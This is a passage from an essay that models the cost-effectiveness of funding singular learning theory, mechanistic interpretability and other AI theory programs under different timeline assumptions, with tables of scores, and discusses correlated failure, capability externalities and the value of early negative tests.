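Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 0.04. Raising q by one point adds 0.01 × (3 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.04, so an extra point of probability adds the same value in either program. Without the bonus, a point adds 0.01 for SLT and 0.03 for interpretability.

The bonus helps SLT more because interpretability is more likely to succeed. If the bonus were 20, a point would be worth 0.07 for SLT and 0.05 for interpretability. So a supporter of interpretability who expects it to succeed has a reason to fund a less promising program that would complete it. This reason is weaker if the bonus is smaller, and there is little evidence that the bonus is large. So far, the measured links between circuits and geometry in language models have mostly helped researchers interpret the geometry.

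### Three sets of assumptions for four programs

Comparing all four programs requires a few more inputs. SLT's spending includes money already committed to it. The two theory programs gain fewer points per doubling than the others because they can fully succeed only if their results extend from idealized models to real training.

| Program | Total spending | Points added per doubling | Years to results | Value alone |
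|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLT | $20 million | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | $500 million | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Infinite-width and dynamical theories | $100 million | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Empirical science of training | $1 billion | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The short-timelines scenario uses h = 0.35 and the long-timelines scenario uses h = 0.1, both without a bonus for joint success. The strong-complementarity scenario keeps h at 0.35 but adds 10 units for each of the two theory programs that succeeds along with interpretability. The bonus is calculated with a 0.3 probability of success for interpretability and 0.1 for each theory program. It arrives only once the slower program in the pair has succeeded, so the window must stay open for 8 years.

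The next table gives the value of another $1 million in hundred-thousandths of a unit. For SLT under short timelines, the money adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success. Multiplying this by the 6.1% chance of arriving in time and a value of 1 gives 0.000086, which appears in the table as 8.6.

| Program | Short timelines | Long timelines | Strong complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLT | 8.6 | 63.3 | 34.2 |
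| Mechanistic interpretability | 15.1 | 32.0 | 16.9 |
| Infinite-width and dynamical theories | 1.7 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Empirical science of training | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

Interpretability leads under short timelines, and SLT leads in the other two cases. Without a bonus, the lead changes at h = 0.24, which corresponds to about a 21% chance that the window closes in the first year. At h = 0.35, SLT needs a bonus of 2.7 units to take the lead, which is much less than the 10 in the table.

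SLT's lead under long timelines depends on its small budget. The lead disappears once SLT's total spending reaches about $40 million, twice the assumed amount. If SLT received another $160 million, its score would fall to about 7, below infinite-width and dynamical theories. Halving the 2 points per doubling also removes the lead, so someone only moderately more skeptical of SLT would prefer interpretability in both cases without a bonus.

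The definition of success matters under short timelines. If SLT could produce in 3 years a partial tool worth a third as much as its full success, and each doubling still added 2 points, its score would be 16.4, slightly ahead of interpretability. SLT would also lead if every program took half as long and h stayed at 0.35, with a score of 34.7 to interpretability's 25.6. If h doubled as well, the scores would return to 8.6 and 15.1.

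The low scores for the empirical science of training come mostly from its $1 billion in past spending, nearly all of it aimed at performance. A narrower area, such as how training settings affect which rule a network learns, might have received only $10 million. With the other inputs unchanged, its score under short timelines would be 241, far above every program in the table. A narrow area within interpretability could score higher for the same reason. Almost any topic looks neglected if defined narrowly enough, so a fair comparison must also assign a lower value to success in a narrower area.

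The inputs are also hard to reconcile. If each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points, a 30% chance of success for interpretability requires six doublings of its $500 million, or $32 billion of effort within three years. That is plausible only with a large amount of cheap AI labor. Otherwise the 30% is too high, which would weaken the case for SLT as a partner.

### Correlated failure

The programs could all fail for the same reason, such as trained networks having no structure simple enough for people to understand. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such structure exists, and that if it does, SLT has a 20% chance of success and interpretability 60%. Their overall chances are still 10% and 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, compared with 37% if their outcomes were independent. Funding both therefore gives slightly less protection against failure.

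However, correlation raises the chance that both succeed from 3% to 6%, so the joint bonus contributes 0.6 units instead of 0.3. Correlation therefore helps a funder who needs both programs to work, though it hurts one who wants at least one to work. Researchers can make some failures less correlated by using different data and assumptions, but every program still has the same limited time to succeed.

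### Gains to AI capability

A program that helps developers build more capable AI can increase h for every program. If it raises h from 0.35 to 0.40, the chance that an 8-year result arrives in time falls from 6.1% to 4.1%, a loss of a third. For a 3-year result, the chance falls from 35% to 30%. Slow theoretical work is therefore especially vulnerable to capability gains, including any that it causes.

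Scaling laws and μP carry the clearest risk because developers already use them. SLT and interpretability could have similar effects if developers could use them to learn which data produces a useful ability or how to repair a weak one. Even measurements of research progress can help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

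A donor should count only the harm that the extra money causes. Another $1 million for general research on scaling would probably change h very little, just as it would add little to the program's success. The same money could have a larger effect on both harm and success in a small program with few other funders.

### The value of an early negative result

Suppose SLT is equally likely to gain 4 points per doubling or none, which averages to the 2 points used above, and that a $1 million test would quickly show which. Under long timelines, SLT's score would be about 127 if it works and zero if it doesn't, compared with 32 for interpretability. Without the test, a donor would fund SLT for its average score of 63. With the test, the donor could switch to interpretability if SLT doesn't work, which would raise the average score by 16 for each later $1 million. The test would be worth its cost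 if it guided more than about $4 million of later spending.

Under short timelines, the donor would start with interpretability, which scores 15, and SLT would score only 17 even if it works. The test would then have to guide about $15 million of spending to be worth running. A test with a clear result is therefore worth more if there is time to act on it, or if it could change how a large budget is spent.

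We learn much less from waiting for SLT to succeed than from testing it directly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem is solvable, spread evenly over ten doublings of spending. After five doublings without success, the chance that it is solvable has fallen only to one in three. The chance of success in the next doubling has risen from 5% to 6.7%, because the failures have ruled out the easier possibilities.

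Planning when to stop also reduces the time lost if a bet fails. A reader of the Global Priorities Project article gave the example of an engineer who thinks a bridge design has a 25% chance of being possible, and who would lower this to below 10% after working for some time without success. When deciding whether to start, the engineer should count the time lost to failure only up to the point of giving up. Similarly, a student who would leave SLT after a failed two-year test should count failure as a loss of two years, even if full success would take eight.
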